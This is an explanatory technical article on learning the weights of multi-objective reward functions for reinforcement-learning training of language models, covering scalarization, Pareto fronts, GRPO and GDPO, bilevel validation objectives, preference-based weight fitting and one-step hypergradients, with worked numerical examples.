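# Learning the weights of a multi-objective reward function from a validation set, and the risks of doing so

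## What objective weights do, and why one would learn them

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers often want several things from one system, so they train it on several rewards at once. In *GDPO*, for example, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write programs with one reward for passing tests, another for staying under a length limit and a third for running without errors. The algorithm needs a single number, so developers usually multiply each reward by a weight and add the results. The weights determine how much of one objective the system will give up to gain on another. Most developers choose the weights by hand, but they can also learn them by computing how a score on held-out data would change if each weight changed slightly, then moving the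 weights in the direction that improves the score.

Suppose a company is training a coding assistant to give correct programs, short answers and clear explanations, and it has a scorer for each. Correctness is the share of a problem's tests that the program passes. Brevity falls from 1 for a very short answer to 0 for an answer at the length limit. Clarity is a score between 0 and 1 that a second language model gives the explanation. Each of these scores is a reward component. The total reward is their weighted sum, also known as linear scalarization, in which each component is multiplied by its objective weight and the results are added. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

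The table shows two answers to the same programming problem under two weightings, with the weights listed in the order correctness, brevity, clarity. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used these weightings to train models on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

| | Correctness | Brevity | Clarity | Sum at 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Sum at 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 |
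|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.550 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.713 |

A wins under the first weighting and B under the second. The answers tie on clarity, so A wins only if correctness weighs more than 1.75 times as much as brevity. Equal weights therefore favor B, even though its program fails four tests in ten. The scale of each score also matters. In a tool-use task that Liu and colleagues trained on, correctness ran from −3 to 3 and correct formatting from 0 to 1, so at equal weights correctness could change the sum six times as much as formatting could.

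### What a weighted sum can and cannot select

The weights ultimately select a policy, which has an average score on each component. A policy is wasteful if another does at least as well on every component and better on at least one. The scores of the policies that are not wasteful form the Pareto front, where no component can improve without another getting worse. Different weights lead to different points on the front, but some points may be unreachable with any weights.

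This example ignores clarity and assumes that training could produce only three policies. The first averages 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the second has those scores reversed, and the third gets 0.45 on both. None of them beats another on both objectives, so all three lie on the front. With weight *w* on correctness and 1 − *w* on brevity, the first two policies score 0.1 + 0.8*w* and 0.9 − 0.8*w*. The larger of these is always at least 0.5, so the third policy, which scores 0.45 whatever *w* is, never has the highest score.

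On a graph of correctness against brevity, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the sum means moving that line outward until it is about to leave the set of attainable results. The last points it touches can be at corners or where the front bulges outward, but not where the front curves inward. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that on a small benchmark whose front has such an inward curve, a learner with 11 different weight settings still failed to recover the front.

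Papers on language models tend to state this limit too broadly. Lu and colleagues write that fixed weights provably miss non-convex parts of the front, which is true where such parts exist. But Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that when policies may randomize freely, the attainable average scores form a convex shape, and positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. In the example, tossing a coin to choose between the two lopsided policies gives an average of 0.5 on each component, which beats the balanced policy on both. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains a proof, for its setting, that with K objectives a mixture of at most K non-random policies is enough.

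A language model does randomize, since it samples its words. It is less clear whether a network of fixed size will find the right mixture after a finite amount of training. Lu and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the complicated relation between a network's parameters and its average scores. So dents are possible in practice, though the theory doesn't guarantee them.

Qiu and colleagues point out that randomizing also leaves a problem, because all the coin-toss mixtures lie on a straight stretch of the front. At equal weights every mixture scores 0.5, so the weights don't favor the even mixture over either extreme. At any other weights, one of the extremes scores highest. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the best policy from one end to the other, which is awkward for any method that adjusts weights in small steps.

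Other ways of combining scores avoid this. Chebyshev scalarization, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) presents as the standard alternative, minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and can select points inside a dent. Learning the weights of a weighted sum does not make those points reachable, because it only changes the slope of a straight line.

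### How a policy learns from the sum

A policy's parameters affect the reward only through the responses that the policy happens to produce, and nobody can list all possible responses to see how their probabilities would shift. Policy gradient methods get around this by sampling. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace the derivation to Williams's REINFORCE method of 1992. For a single response *y* to a prompt *x*, with reward *R*, it comes down to

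$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J$ for the expected reward and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to the response. In practice the algorithm samples some responses and adjusts the parameters to make each one more likely in proportion to its reward. Most versions replace the raw reward with the advantage, the amount by which a response beats what the policy usually earns on that prompt, because this makes the estimate less noisy. The formula is linear in the reward. The gradient of a weighted sum is thus the weighted sum of the components' own gradients, and each objective weight works as a dial on one component's pull.

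Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy gradient method that computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) first described the algorithm, which samples a group of responses to a prompt (64 in the original experiments), scores each one, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves memory, since older methods needed another large network to estimate the typical reward. If answers A and B form a group of two, the first weighting gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, so training makes A more likely. The second weighting reverses the signs, so training makes B more likely.

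After normalization, the advantages are the same size in both cases, even though A led by 0.025 in the first and B led by about 0.16 in the second. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO gives many different combinations of rewards the same advantages, and they proposed GDPO, which normalizes each component separately before applying the weights. This changes what a weight means, so weights that suit one algorithm may be wrong for another. For answers A and B, the break-even ratio of the correctness weight to the brevity weight falls from 1.75 to 1 under GDPO, because each component now contributes +1 or −1 before weighting.

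### Four ways to set the weights

The simplest way to set weights is to choose numbers and keep them fixed. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the prevailing practice for language models with several rewards. But people are poor at predicting what a weight will do. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with one reward for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). They held the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight. Cutting it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a competition benchmark, by at most 1.3 percentage points. At 0.25 the share clearly rose, so a developer who expected the effect to be proportional to the change in weight would have been wrong.

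Their explanation is that keeping answers short was so much easier than getting them right that the model maximized the length reward at almost any weight. They had more success changing the length reward so that a short answer earned it only if the answer was also correct. With this change, accuracy on AIME under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Some problems that seem to be caused by bad weights are caused by badly designed reward components, and no method of weighting will fix them.

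Trying several values is more reliable than guessing, and for two or three components it may be all a developer needs. But the number of training runs grows quickly with the number of components. Three components leave two free ratios, so trying five values for each takes 25 runs. Ten components, with five values per ratio, would take nearly two million. Each run also keeps its weights fixed throughout, although the best balance may change during training.

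That last point is why one might set weights by a formula that updates during training. He and colleagues watched a model learn to call software tools, and its correctness reward leveled off around steps 25 to 30, when its format reward had only begun to climb. Their formula weights each component in proportion to its spread within the current batch of responses, relative to its mean. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead reduce a component's weight as it saturates, meaning that its score nears the maximum and hardly varies between responses. With their strength parameter at 1, a default-like setting, a brevity score averaging 0.9 out of 1 would keep a tenth of its original weight, and a correctness score averaging 0.5 would keep half.

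These formulas take almost no compute, and the reported gains are modest. On a tool-use benchmark, He and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 32.55% to 33.53%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 36.27% to 36.35%. Wang and colleagues' method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons. A more serious limitation is that the formulas measure whether a component still varies or has room to rise, not whether raising it would make the assistant better. A worthless component that was hard for the policy to improve would keep its weight or even gain some.

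Lu and colleagues come closer to asking how useful each component is. One of their methods raises a component's weight when its gradient is large and points the same way as the gradients of the others. In their runs on mathematics, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. But the method uses only gradients from the training data, so it favors components that agree with each other without checking them against an outside standard.

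The remaining way supplies such a standard. The developer keeps some data, the validation set, out of the policy's training and uses it to compute a validation score, which the weights are meant to improve. For the coding assistant, this score might be the share of unseen programming problems that the assistant solves. The hypergradient is the derivative of the validation score with respect to the objective weights, taken through the policy's training. It gives the direction in which to move all the weights at once.

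Learning the weights is attractive partly because it can handle many of them at once. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) followed derivatives back through an entire training run and could tune thousands of settings together, far more than trial runs allow. But a gradient through a whole run is available only after the run ends. To learn the weights within a single run, the developer has to update them while the policy is still training. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* describes a way of carrying derivatives forward alongside training that suits such real-time updates. The weights can then also change as components saturate, as they do when a formula sets them. However, He and colleagues object that methods which derive weights from gradients need several extra passes through the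 network at every step, which they consider prohibitive for large language models.

### The bilevel problem

Learning weights from a validation set means solving one optimization inside another. The inner one trains a policy on the weighted sum, for given weights. The outer one looks for the weights whose trained policy gets the best validation score. In symbols,

$$w^{*}\in\arg\max_{w}\;V\big(\theta^{*}(w)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^{*}(w)\in\arg\max_{\theta}\;\sum_{k}w_k\,J_k(\theta).$$

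Here $w_k$ is the weight on component $k$, $J_k(\theta)$ is the average of that component on the training prompts under a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $V$ is the validation score. The weights are usually non-negative and add up to 1. They affect $V$ only by changing the policy that training produces.

The weights have to be chosen using a separate outer score rather than the weighted sum itself. For any given policy, the sum is linear in the weights, so the quickest way to raise it is to put all the weight on whichever component is already highest. An assistant that answered like B would end up with a weight of 1 on brevity and 0 on correctness, and its total would rise from 0.675 to 0.9 even though its answers stayed the same.

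*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) uses this two-level structure as a safeguard. The outer score is the primary reward, which measures whether the task was done, and the inner reward adds the designer's hints about how to do it. If a hint misleads the policy, the outer optimization can lower its weight to zero. The safeguard doesn't cover errors in the primary reward, which the method assumes is correct.

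The method rests on several assumptions. Gupta and colleagues assume that the inner training settles at a definite policy for each reward function. *Multi-Objective Bilevel Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies bilevel problems with several outer scores, assumes that the inner problem is strongly convex, so it has exactly one solution and the hypergradient is well defined. Training a large neural network does not meet that condition, and in practice nobody trains to the end before each change of the objective weights, so the hypergradient used is an approximation. The validation score must also respond to small changes in the weights. In the length experiment of Liu and colleagues, behavior barely changed between weights of 1 and 0.5, so a gradient taken there would probably have been small and noisy.

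The most important assumption is that the validation score reflects what the developer wants. If the score measures correctness well and clarity badly, weight can move from clarity to correctness for that reason alone. Measurement drift is this shift of weight toward objectives that are easier to measure, beyond what their importance justifies.

### Early history

The outer half of the method, which uses validation error to set the weights, is about thirty years old. In the 1990s, researchers training neural networks commonly added a penalty on large parameters to the training error, to keep the network from fitting noise. The training criterion was therefore already a weighted sum of two terms, with a single number setting the strength of the penalty. Researchers commonly chose this number by training again for each candidate value and comparing errors on held-out data. Larsen, Hansen and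 colleagues (1996), in *Design and regularization of neural networks*, studied how best to use a validation set for this choice. Andersen, Larsen and colleagues, in *Adaptive Regularization of Neural Classifiers*, adjusted the penalty strengths step by step to reduce the validation error. Bengio (2000), in *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters*, gave a general formula for the gradient of a selection criterion with respect to such settings, using second derivatives of the training criterion.

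Around 2010, Satinder Singh and colleagues arrived at a similar structure in reinforcement learning. They proposed judging a reward function by the behavior of an agent that learns from it. In their view, the best reward to train on may differ from the designer's own measure of success, because a limited agent may do better on that measure when it learns from a different reward. Gupta and colleagues cite this optimal rewards framework as their inspiration and use gradients to adjust the reward.

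The penalty on large parameters was only a tool for reducing error on new data, which was an obvious thing to minimize. With the coding assistant, however, the company wants correctness, brevity and clarity each for its own sake, so it has to decide what the validation set should score before it can learn how to weigh them.

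## Deciding what the validation set scores and which weights are learned

The company with the coding assistant has three scorers and a set of held-out prompts. Before it can compute a hypergradient, it has to decide how to turn results on those prompts into a validation score, and whether to learn three fixed weights or a rule that varies the weights by prompt.

### Keeping the learned weights out of the score

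An obvious candidate for the validation score is the training objective itself, computed on held-out prompts with the current weights. The trouble with it is easiest to see with losses, which measure error and which training tries to make small. Suppose the assistant's validation losses are 0.3 for correctness, 0.4 for brevity and 0.5 for clarity. The weighted loss is 1.2 with every weight at 1, 0.6 with every weight at 0.5, and 0 with every weight at 0. Zero is the lowest value possible, and the assistant did not have to improve to reach it. The derivative with respect to one weight shows why:

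$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_k}\sum_j w_j L_j(\theta^{*}(w))=L_k+\sum_j w_j\,\frac{\partial L_j(\theta^{*}(w))}{\partial w_k}.$$

The sum on the right measures how the weight changes the trained model, which is what the developer wants to know. The term $L_k$ is the loss itself. It stays positive as long as the model makes errors, so it pushes the weight down regardless of how important the objective is.

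Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, described this collapse for training losses. They trained one network to label the objects in a street scene and estimate their depth, and noted that weights learned directly in a sum of losses "quickly converge to zero". To prevent this, they replaced each weighted loss with $L/(2\sigma^2)+\log\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is a learned noise level for the task. Lowering the weight now requires raising $\sigma$, which the logarithm penalizes. For a given loss, the best $\sigma^2$ equals $L$, so the weight is $1/(2L)$. A task with a loss of 0.1 therefore gets ten times the weight of a task with a loss of 1, regardless of which task matters more. *SLAW* (2021), a paper on balancing tasks, notes this inverse relation and omits the method from its results because training became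 unstable once the loss was very small.

Making the weights add up to 1 also prevents them from all being zero, but then all the weight goes to the best-scoring component, as it did with answer B. The reliable fix is to use the learned weights only in training. *Auto-λ* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2022) does this and multiplies the validation losses by constants that a person chooses. Setting all the constants to 1 treats the tasks as equally important.

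The value judgment therefore moves from the training weights to the validation score, where the company must decide how much brevity it would give up for a point of correctness. This is probably easier than choosing training weights, because people can look at the results they are comparing, whereas the effect of a training weight is hard to foresee. In the GDPO experiments, for example, halving the length weight barely changed how many answers ran too long. But if the company misjudges the tradeoff, the learned weights will reflect that mistake.

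### One primary objective, or a fixed sum

The company could score a single objective and treat the others as aids to it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) did this in reinforcement learning in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*. In one of their tasks, an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, and the true reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. A shaping reward, an extra reward that encodes advice, is 0.1 whenever the push has the same sign as the pole's angle. As in the work of Gupta and colleagues, the algorithm adjusts the weight on the shaping reward based only on the true reward. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bilevel reward shaping in general this way. In supervised learning, Navon, Achituve and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation*, likewise set aside a small part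 of the data and scored only the main task on it.

With a single primary objective, the developer doesn't have to decide how to trade objectives off against each other, and can see which auxiliary rewards are harmful. When Hu and colleagues supplied harmful shaping rewards, their algorithms learned to ignore them or even turn them into useful ones. However, the auxiliary objectives then count only if they improve the primary one. If the company scored only correctness, clarity would keep its weight only to the extent that training for clear explanations also made the programs more correct. If the company wants clear explanations for their own sake, that score is wrong, even if the optimization works perfectly.

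A fixed sum gives every objective some value. The company might score 0.5 times correctness plus 0.25 times brevity plus 0.25 times clarity, and keep those constants fixed while the training weights change. This may reduce performance on each objective. On three vision tasks, Liu and colleagues measured an average gain over single-task networks of 8.2% when all three tasks counted equally, and of at least 9.7% when only one task counted at a time. Equal constants can still favor some objectives, because the scale of each score matters here as it does in the training reward.

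A fixed sum can make learning the training weights unnecessary. Suppose the validation score adds the same three components that the policy trains on, the validation prompts resemble the training prompts, and training finds the best policy for any weights. Then the best training weights are the constants in the score. Learning can improve on them only where one of these conditions fails. For example, training may stop early, or the policy may overfit to one component. Perhaps the strongest case for learning the weights is when the validation set uses a better measure than training does. The company might pay people to rate clarity on a few hundred validation answers, but it could never do so for every answer produced in training.

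Some validation scores have no explicit weighting constants, so the choice of validation data determines how much each objective counts. *Less is More* (2026) studies how much text a language model should train on from sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and uses one unweighted validation loss as a proxy for the model's later capability. If most of the validation text were code, the learned mixture would tend to favor sources that help with code. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) has a clearer example. It learns weights for groups of training answers, using a validation set made up only of answers marked as chosen in preference data. This choice of validation set makes it predictable that a successful method should put more weight on the chosen group in training.

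### Several validation scores at once

A developer who doesn't want to fix the constants can keep the validation scores apart. Ye, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Meta Learning*, gave each task its own validation loss and looked for training weights that improve the whole list:

$$\min_{w}\;\big(L_1(\theta^{*}(w)),\dots,L_K(\theta^{*}(w))\big),\qquad 0\le w_k\le 1.$$

A list of validation losses has no single lowest value, so the algorithm aims for a result on the Pareto front. At each step it computes one hypergradient per loss and finds the shortest mixture of them, using non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. If the mixture's length is above zero, a small step along it improves every objective. If the length is zero, no direction improves them all, and the weights are Pareto stationary. Pareto stationarity is necessary for a Pareto-optimal result but does not guarantee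 one.

Suppose that raising the correctness weight improves validation correctness at a rate of 2, raising the clarity weight improves validation clarity at a rate of 1, and neither affects the other objective. The two hypergradients are then (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their shortest mixture is 0.2 of the first plus 0.8 of the second, or (0.4, 0.8). Moving the weights in that direction improves both objectives at a rate of 0.8 and raises the clarity weight twice as fast as the correctness weight.

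This apparently impartial choice depends on the units of the scores. If clarity ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its hypergradient would be (0, 10) and the shortest mixture would be about (1.92, 0.38). The correctness weight would then rise five times as fast as the clarity weight, even though the answers and the company's wishes were the same. Keeping the scores separate removes the constants from the formula, but the scales of the scores still affect which point on the front the algorithm reaches.

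Ye and colleagues tested the method on four image-classification tasks from the Office-Home dataset. It reached an average accuracy of 80.31%, compared with 79.65% for equal weights and 79.56% for a separate network for each task. Three other automatic weighting methods, including Kendall and colleagues', did worse than equal weights. The validation losses seem to have helped, but the gain over equal weights was only 0.66 percentage points, and equal weights did slightly better on one of the four tasks. The algorithm also returns a single solution and has no setting for choosing a different balance.

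Later methods add such a setting. Zhang and colleagues distinguish several ways of using a list of preferences over the validation scores. A developer can state the preferences in advance, map part of the front and then choose, alternate between the two, or apply some overall criterion without preferences. They favor mapping the front first, partly because preferences are hard to state in advance and partly because the stated balance may not correspond to any point on the front. The computation grows in proportion to the number of validation scores, since each needs its own hypergradient.

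Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, applied the idea to language models. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and kept a separate validation loss for each of the five. They then set a preference of 0.96 for one criterion and 0.01 for each of the others, and repeated this for different criteria. The model generally did better on a criterion when they favored it. Their learned weights set the proportions of training data, so the result does not show that the method works for reward components. But a developer who has to pick one model still has to make a value judgment, by choosing how much to prefer each criterion.

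### Fitting weights to human choices

People may find it easier to choose between two answers than to state an exchange rate. A developer can collect such choices and look for weights that explain them. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depend on the difference between their weighted sums:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(a-b)}}.$$

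Here $a$ and $b$ list the component scores of the two answers, and $w$ lists the weights. Equal weighted sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the sum of $-\log P$ over those choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and recommends judging the result partly by how well it predicts choices not used in the fitting.

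Suppose a labeler makes three choices, each between two of the coding assistant's answers. For each choice, the table shows how the preferred answer's scores differ from the rejected answer's, and what the choice implies if the labeler makes no mistakes.

| Choice | Correctness | Brevity | Clarity | Implication for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +0.4 | −0.7 | 0 | Correctness more than 1.75 times brevity |
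| C over D | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0 | Correctness less than 3 times brevity |
| E over F | −0.1 | 0 | +0.5 | Clarity more than a fifth of correctness |

Starting from weights of 1/3 each, the model gives the three choices probabilities of 47.5%, 53.3% and 53.3%. To improve the fit, the algorithm multiplies each choice's row of differences by one minus the probability of that choice, then adds up the three rows, so the choices the current weights predict worst count most. The result is about +0.07 for correctness, −0.09 for brevity and +0.23 for clarity, and the algorithm moves the weights a little in that direction. The weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 satisfy all three conditions, but so do many others, and three choices are too few to determine which of them is best.

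In this method the weights appear in the score but do not collapse to zero. With every weight at zero, the model gives each choice a probability of 50%, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, per comparison. Weights that predict the choices better than a coin toss have a lower loss. If the choices are perfectly consistent, however, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so a developer has to limit their size. For example, at weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 the model gives A only a 50.6% chance of beating B, and multiplying all three weights by 20 raises this to 62%. The size of the weights reflects how predictable people's choices are, and only the ratios between them express the trade-off.

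Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use this fact to reduce *n* weights to *n* − 1 free quantities. They treat each choice as a cut through the set of possible weights, as in the last column of the table, and pick each new comparison to remove a large part of what remains. The number of comparisons needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and only logarithmically with the desired precision. This assumes that the labeler is consistent and has preferences that a weighted sum can represent. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, on similar assumptions, that relatively few comparisons can be enough.

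In practice the numbers are larger. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used 1,000 comparisons when the labels had no noise and 2,000 when they did. In another experiment, a language model labeled the pairs after reading a description of the objectives. For one objective in an insulin-dosing task, the fitted reward's ranking of outcomes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true reward's, compared with 0.27 for a reward function that a language model wrote directly from the same description. On one of two traffic objectives, however, the method did worse than direct writing. No people labeled pairs in these experiments. The outcomes being compared were also imaginary, and some were physically impossible. It is not yet known whether people can judge such outcomes sensibly.

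When labelers disagree, pooling their choices gives one set of weights that depends on who did the labeling and which pairs they saw. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore disputes that preference labels are more neutral than constants. Nobody has to write down what clarity is worth, but the choice of labelers still affects its weight, as the choice of constants does in a fixed sum. If the company recruited mostly expert programmers, who may need little explanation, the fitted weight on clarity would probably be lower than beginners would like.

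Fitting weights to labels takes little compute because the formula involves no policy training and so requires no hypergradient. But the weights then describe which finished answers people like, and the best weights for training a limited policy may be different. To take training into account, the company could use the share of comparisons that its trained policy wins as the validation score. It would then need fresh labels whenever the policy's answers changed, or a model that predicts what people would choose.

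In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)*, presented at AAAI in 2026, Liu, Kong and Zhang had a language model write several reward components for a robot. They alternated between fitting the components' weights to preference data and training the policy toward the new balance, while trying to stay near the Pareto front. They restricted the weights to a simplex (no negative weights, and a sum of 1) because a short list of shares is quick to fit and easy for people to inspect. On a cabinet-opening task, the robot did better than one trained on an expert's reward. However, the method differed from its rivals in both the reward and the training algorithm, so the results do not isolate the benefit of restricting the weights.

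A simplex also limits the probabilities the logistic model can produce. The coding assistant's scores all lie between 0 and 1, so two weighted sums can differ by at most 1, and the model can never give either option more than a 73% chance of winning. One solution is to fit a multiplier for this difference along with the weights. With a multiplier of 100, A's lead of 0.025 over B becomes 2.5, and its chance of winning rises to 92%.

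### Global weights or weights that depend on the prompt

The company also has to choose the form of the weights. The simplest is one number per component, used for every prompt, so the coding assistant has three weights.

A developer can keep global weights positive and make them add up to 1 by learning raw numbers $x_k$ and passing them through a softmax:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{x_k}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

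A softmax converts raw numbers $x_k$ into positive weights $w_k$ that sum to 1. For example, raw numbers of 0.69, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The learning algorithm can therefore adjust the raw numbers without constraints, and *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* uses a softmax for its data weights. But small weights change slowly, because a change in $x_k$ moves $w_k$ at a rate of $w_k(1-w_k)$, which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a weight of 0.01. A component that loses nearly all its weight early in training will be slow to regain it, even if giving it more weight would later improve the validation score.

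Weights can also depend on the situation. Hu and colleagues trained a network that gives the shaping reward a different weight for each state and action, so an agent can follow advice where it helps and ignore it elsewhere. Because these weights can be negative, the algorithms could also make harmful advice useful. Negative weights would be risky for the coding assistant, since a negative weight on clarity would train it to explain things badly. Navon and colleagues used a network that combines all the losses, which amounts to giving each training example its own weights. They found that training was more stable, and results were as good or better, when they prevented the network from rewarding a higher loss.

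*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early example for language models. Its reward model scores an answer on 19 objectives, and a gating network sets the weight of each objective based on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid, because safety should dominate when a prompt invites a dangerous answer but matters less when a student asks for help with mathematics. They trained the gating network on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, using the logistic model with a fitted multiplier that started at 100.

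Most of the 19 scores tended to rise with answer length. Non-negative weights can't cancel a bias that most of the scores share, so Wang and colleagues first subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, choosing the multiple that made the result uncorrelated with verbosity. The finished model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers. An ordinary reward model built on the same language model scored 83.6. Wang and colleagues did not report a version with 19 fixed weights, so the improvement may come more from the separate objectives or the additional data than from varying the weights by prompt.

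The gating network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, with about 2.1 million parameters in the connections between those layers alone. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) varies the weights even more finely. It trains a student model to imitate a teacher and gives each token of an answer its own weight, which can be negative.

| Form | Numbers to learn | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Global weights | One per component | Read the list, allowing for the scale of each component |
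| Global weights through a softmax | One per component | Read the list as shares of 1, with the same allowance |
| Gating network of Wang and colleagues | Over 2 million for 19 components | Run it on many prompts and compare the weights |
| Token weights of *Reward-Aligned Distillation* | One per token | Examine individual answers |

A gating network's average weights don't show how it weights particular prompts. An average safety weight of 0.2 could mean 0.9 on the eighth of prompts that are dangerous and 0.1 on the rest, as a developer would hope. It could also mean zero on the dangerous prompts and about 0.23 on the others. More parameters also make it easier for the weights to overfit the validation set.

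A developer can often get this flexibility without a gating network by building the condition into a reward component. Shi and Knox defend linear rewards partly on the grounds that any nonlinearity can go into the components. The GDPO experiments did this by giving the length reward only to correct answers. The company could likewise count safety only on prompts that a filter marks as dangerous, which would make the condition a rule that anyone can read. For an assistant with three components, global weights seem the better starting point, and the hypergradient then has only three numbers.

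## Computing the gradient of the validation score with respect to the weights

To compute the three numbers in the coding assistant's hypergradient, the company has to work out how a change in each weight affects the policy's parameters, and how that in turn affects the validation score. For a single training step, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### One training step

The training gradient of component $k$, written $g_k$, has one entry for each parameter of the policy. The entry gives the rate at which the component's average rises as that parameter increases. One training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to

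$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\sum_k w_k\,g_k.$$

If the weight $w_k$ were larger by a small amount $\delta$, the parameters would end up farther along by $\eta\,\delta\,g_k$. The effect on the score depends on the validation gradient $v$, which is the gradient of the validation score at the new parameters. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial V(\theta')}{\partial w_k}=\eta\;g_k\cdot v.$$

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A weight is worth raising if training on its component moves the policy in a direction that also improves the validation score. If the two directions conflict, the derivative is negative and the weight should fall. If they are unrelated, the derivative is close to zero.

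Suppose the policy has only two parameters, and the company trains it on correctness and brevity. The training gradient is (2, 0) for correctness and (0, 1) for brevity. The validation gradient is (1, 0.2), and the step size is 0.1. The training gradients' inner products with the validation gradient are 2 and 0.2, and multiplying by the step size gives derivatives of 0.2 for correctness and 0.02 for brevity. A third component with the training gradient (−1, 1) would have a derivative of −0.08.

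The company now has to turn these derivatives into new weights. *Less is More* uses a multiplicative update, which keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to 1:

$$w_k\leftarrow\frac{w_k\,e^{\rho d_k}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\rho d_j}}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the derivative for component $k$, and $\rho$ is a rate the developer chooses. With a rate of 5 and both weights at 0.5, the update multiplies the correctness weight by $e^{1}$, or 2.72, and the brevity weight by $e^{0.1}$, or 1.11. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.71 and 0.29. A training step would raise the validation score by about 0.110 with the old weights and about 0.148 with the new ones.

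Brevity lost weight even though its derivative was positive, because the weights must add up to 1 and a component gains weight only if its derivative is above the weighted average. If the gradients never changed, five of these updates would take the correctness weight to 0.99, because the one-step estimate is linear in the weights and has no term that favors a mixture. In real training, the correctness gradient shrinks as correctness saturates, and its advantage over brevity shrinks too.

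### Putting the rewards on a common scale

Multiplying the correctness reward by ten, with everything else unchanged, makes its training gradient (20, 0) and its derivative 2. The update then multiplies its weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the new weight is 0.99995, even though the answers and the validation score are the same as before. To keep the same balance in training, the ratio of the correctness weight to the brevity weight should have fallen to a tenth of its former value, but it rose about 8,000-fold.

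The company therefore has to put its reward components on a common scale before it learns any weights. It could give them all the same range, such as 0 to 1, but two rewards with the same range can still have very different gradients if one is easier for the policy to change. It could instead divide each component by its standard deviation across responses, as GDPO does, but this magnifies the noise in a component that hardly varies.

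Another option is to set the weights by a rule that does not depend on the scale of the rewards. In *GradMix*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on several source datasets when the target dataset had only a few labeled examples. They chose the weights that bring the direction of the combined gradient as close as possible to that of the validation gradient. In the example, the combined gradient is $(2w_1, w_2)$, which is parallel to the validation gradient (1, 0.2) when the weights are 0.714 and 0.286. These weights nearly match the earlier result by coincidence. If the correctness reward is made ten times larger, the rule gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the policy still moves in the same direction. The method added about 40% to the training time per batch.

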